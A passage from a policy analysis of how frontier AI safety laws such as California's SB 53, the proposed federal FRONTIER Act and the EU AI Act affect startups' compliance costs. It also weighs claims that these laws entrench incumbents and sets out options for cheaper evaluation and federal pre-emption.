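A startup that only buys access to a model does not evaluate anything, and according to Saxena, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would carry the lightest requirements under the FRONTIER Act. It could still pay indirectly. If a developer with $68 billion in revenue passed on its entire $10.1 million budget in proportion to sales, a startup that spends $1 million a year on access would pay about $150 more. If the developer had only $500 million in revenue, the increase would be about $20,000.

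Even these price increases may not happen. Testing costs about the same however many customers use a model, so the developer has little reason to change the price of each additional request. Prices would be more likely to rise if compliance costs drove some suppliers out of the market and left the rest with less competition.

Contract terms could affect customers more than prices do. To show that its safeguards work, a developer may check customers' identities, keep records of their requests or restrict help with biology and hacking. A startup that writes advertising copy would barely notice, but a biotechnology or security startup might wait weeks for approval and then have to explain confidential research to a supplier that could become a competitor. Developers could reduce this burden by publishing clear approval criteria and a deadline for decisions.

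### Do the laws protect incumbents?

Chamber of Progress argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would give the largest technology companies an unfair advantage. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) makes a similar case against state AI laws in general. It argues that established firms have legal departments that can cope with many different rules, whereas startups with little capital cannot. It also suggests that legislators who want to restrain big technology companies should ask why Anthropic is calling for regulation.

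A compliance cost that is trivial for an incumbent can stop a small competitor, but for frontier models the price of chips is a far higher barrier. Anthropic's support for regulation does not show whether regulation favors large developers. A company may support a rule because it costs rivals more, but Anthropic has also asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models.

Some of Chamber of Progress's complaints do not apply to the current laws. It objected to making developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. SB 53 requires no such certification. It also claimed that large companies favour "derivative" models, which had lighter duties under SB 1047. But adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one, so small companies had at least as much to gain from those lighter duties.

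Its stronger objection was that SB 1047 would have made developers invest in compliance before they knew whether their products would succeed. SB 53 avoids this problem for most startups because its expensive duties begin only after a company has had $500 million in yearly sales. The EU's rules have no such sales threshold, so the objection still partly applies there.

A 2024 study by Encina Advisors concluded that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state if SB 1047 passed, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. The article also reports that AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised an estimated $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half the world total, and that one AI-related sector employed about 111,000 people in California.

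These figures show how much California could lose, but not how much of that a law would drive away. The forecast is untested because the governor vetoed SB 1047. It does not apply directly to SB 53, which has no release ban and exempts far more companies from its main duties.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument. Representative Scott Franklin says in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories.

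The first year of SB 53 fits this reply better than the forecast of an exodus. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models, and Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in a single quarter. This is only weak evidence, because these companies can most easily afford to comply and a boom could hide a modest effect. A better test would compare the number of new frontier developers and the money they raised, in California and elsewhere, before and after January 2026. It would still miss would-be founders who never started a company.

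Moving out of California would do little to help a developer avoid these rules. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without reference to where its offices are, so a developer that moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians could still be subject to the law. New York and Illinois have also adopted nearly the same rules.

SB 53 probably does little to entrench incumbents. The danger is greater under a law that requires outside evaluators, because evaluators are so scarce. Large developers can book the best teams months ahead, while a startup ready to launch its first model might have to wait. Subsidising the startup's fees would not shorten the wait unless the number of evaluators also grew.

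### Making compliance cheaper

The EU does not vary its rules for models with systemic risk by the developer's revenue, but the AI Act requires reporting commitments in its codes of practice to reflect a company's size and capacity. Shorter reports would save small companies time, though regulators would learn less about their models. The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized company can include well-funded startups, since it is based on staff numbers and either turnover or assets. A startup with 200 employees and $20 million in sales could qualify even after spending $2 billion on AI. Regulators should therefore accept shorter reports from small companies but still require the same number of tests.

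Developers could also share tests. If ten companies split the hypothetical $1.25 million cost of building a simulated network like Zero Energy, each would pay $125,000. But the tests would have the same gaps for every company, and a leaked set of questions would become useless to all of them. Shared tests are best for the routine checks that every developer needs, with evaluators adding private tests for each model.

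Governments could pay for part of the work. If a public institute did the outside testing, which costs $480,000 in the hypothetical budget, the company with $50 million in sales would save nearly 1% of its revenue. Khan adds that because there are so few frontier laboratories, government testing could be set up faster than a new private industry and be more independent. But taxpayers would subsidise companies that may already have raised billions, and a shortage of government staff could delay launches.

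SB 53 sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Supporters of SB 1047 had presented an earlier version as a way for startups and researchers to take part in AI development. The cluster would lower the cost of computing, which is a much larger barrier than compliance, but it would not reduce the work of evaluating a model and could bring more companies over the threshold.

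Regulators in different countries could accept the same evaluation report. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a common format that identifies the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge a report written for Brussels without ordering the tests again. If five jurisdictions each required a separate $200,000 evaluation package, a developer would pay $1 million. If they shared one package and four of them each required $30,000 of additions, it would pay $320,000.

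Christoph does not want all evaluators to use the same methods, since different methods can reveal different risks. Regulators would also not have to accept each other's conclusions. This limits the savings, because a regulator could still reject a report and ask for more, but automatic recognition would let one careless regulator's approval count everywhere.

SB 53 already lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if California's Office of Emergency Services has designated them. The federal rules must be at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that breaks them also violates SB 53. The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer could not use it to replace its framework or transparency report.

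Of these options, a common report format would require the smallest trade-off and would help small companies in every jurisdiction. Public testing would help them more, but only if governments hired enough testers.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could also stop states from enforcing their own rules (pre-emption). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December debate that inconsistent state rules are especially burdensome for smaller businesses and may lead some services to leave a state. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers's examples included conflicting rules on age verification.

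Such conflicts may be serious for a small company, but they have little bearing on frontier evaluations. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and these are nearly identical. If a small frontier developer spent $60,000 a year complying in California and another $20,000 each in New York and Illinois, pre-emption would save it at most $100,000 a year. If a federal law imposed similar duties at a cost of $60,000, the saving would fall to $40,000.

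CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers AI laws in general, so it does not show what developers would save on duplicate evaluations.

The stronger argument for pre-emption is that state laws may diverge later. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's failed HB 286 had the same compute threshold as California and a similar $500 million revenue threshold, but would also have required child protection plans for some popular chatbots. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. If ten states each made one such addition, a developer would have ten extra duties to track, even though every law began from the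 same text.

Pre-emption would stop states from responding when Congress does not. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze in an earlier House draft, and he said in the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

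Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let more protective state laws stand, giving up much of the uniformity that companies want. It could also cause lawsuits over which law is more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). For example, a state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law but cover fewer kinds of incident. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections. Developers would then have a common standard, but small ones would be worse off if Congress also copied the strictest threshold.

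The timing of pre-emption could matter as much as the final wording. Khan warns that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system works, and a supporter of the FRONTIER Act quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to stay until their replacements are ready. If Congress passed the July text on 1 July 2027 and pre-emption began at once, California could no longer enforce its framework rules. Federal frameworks would not be due until July 2028, and the first report from an independent verifier might not arrive until October 2029. Congress could avoid this gap by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins. Developers would have to file under the state laws for another year or two, but the large ones already have staff doing that work.
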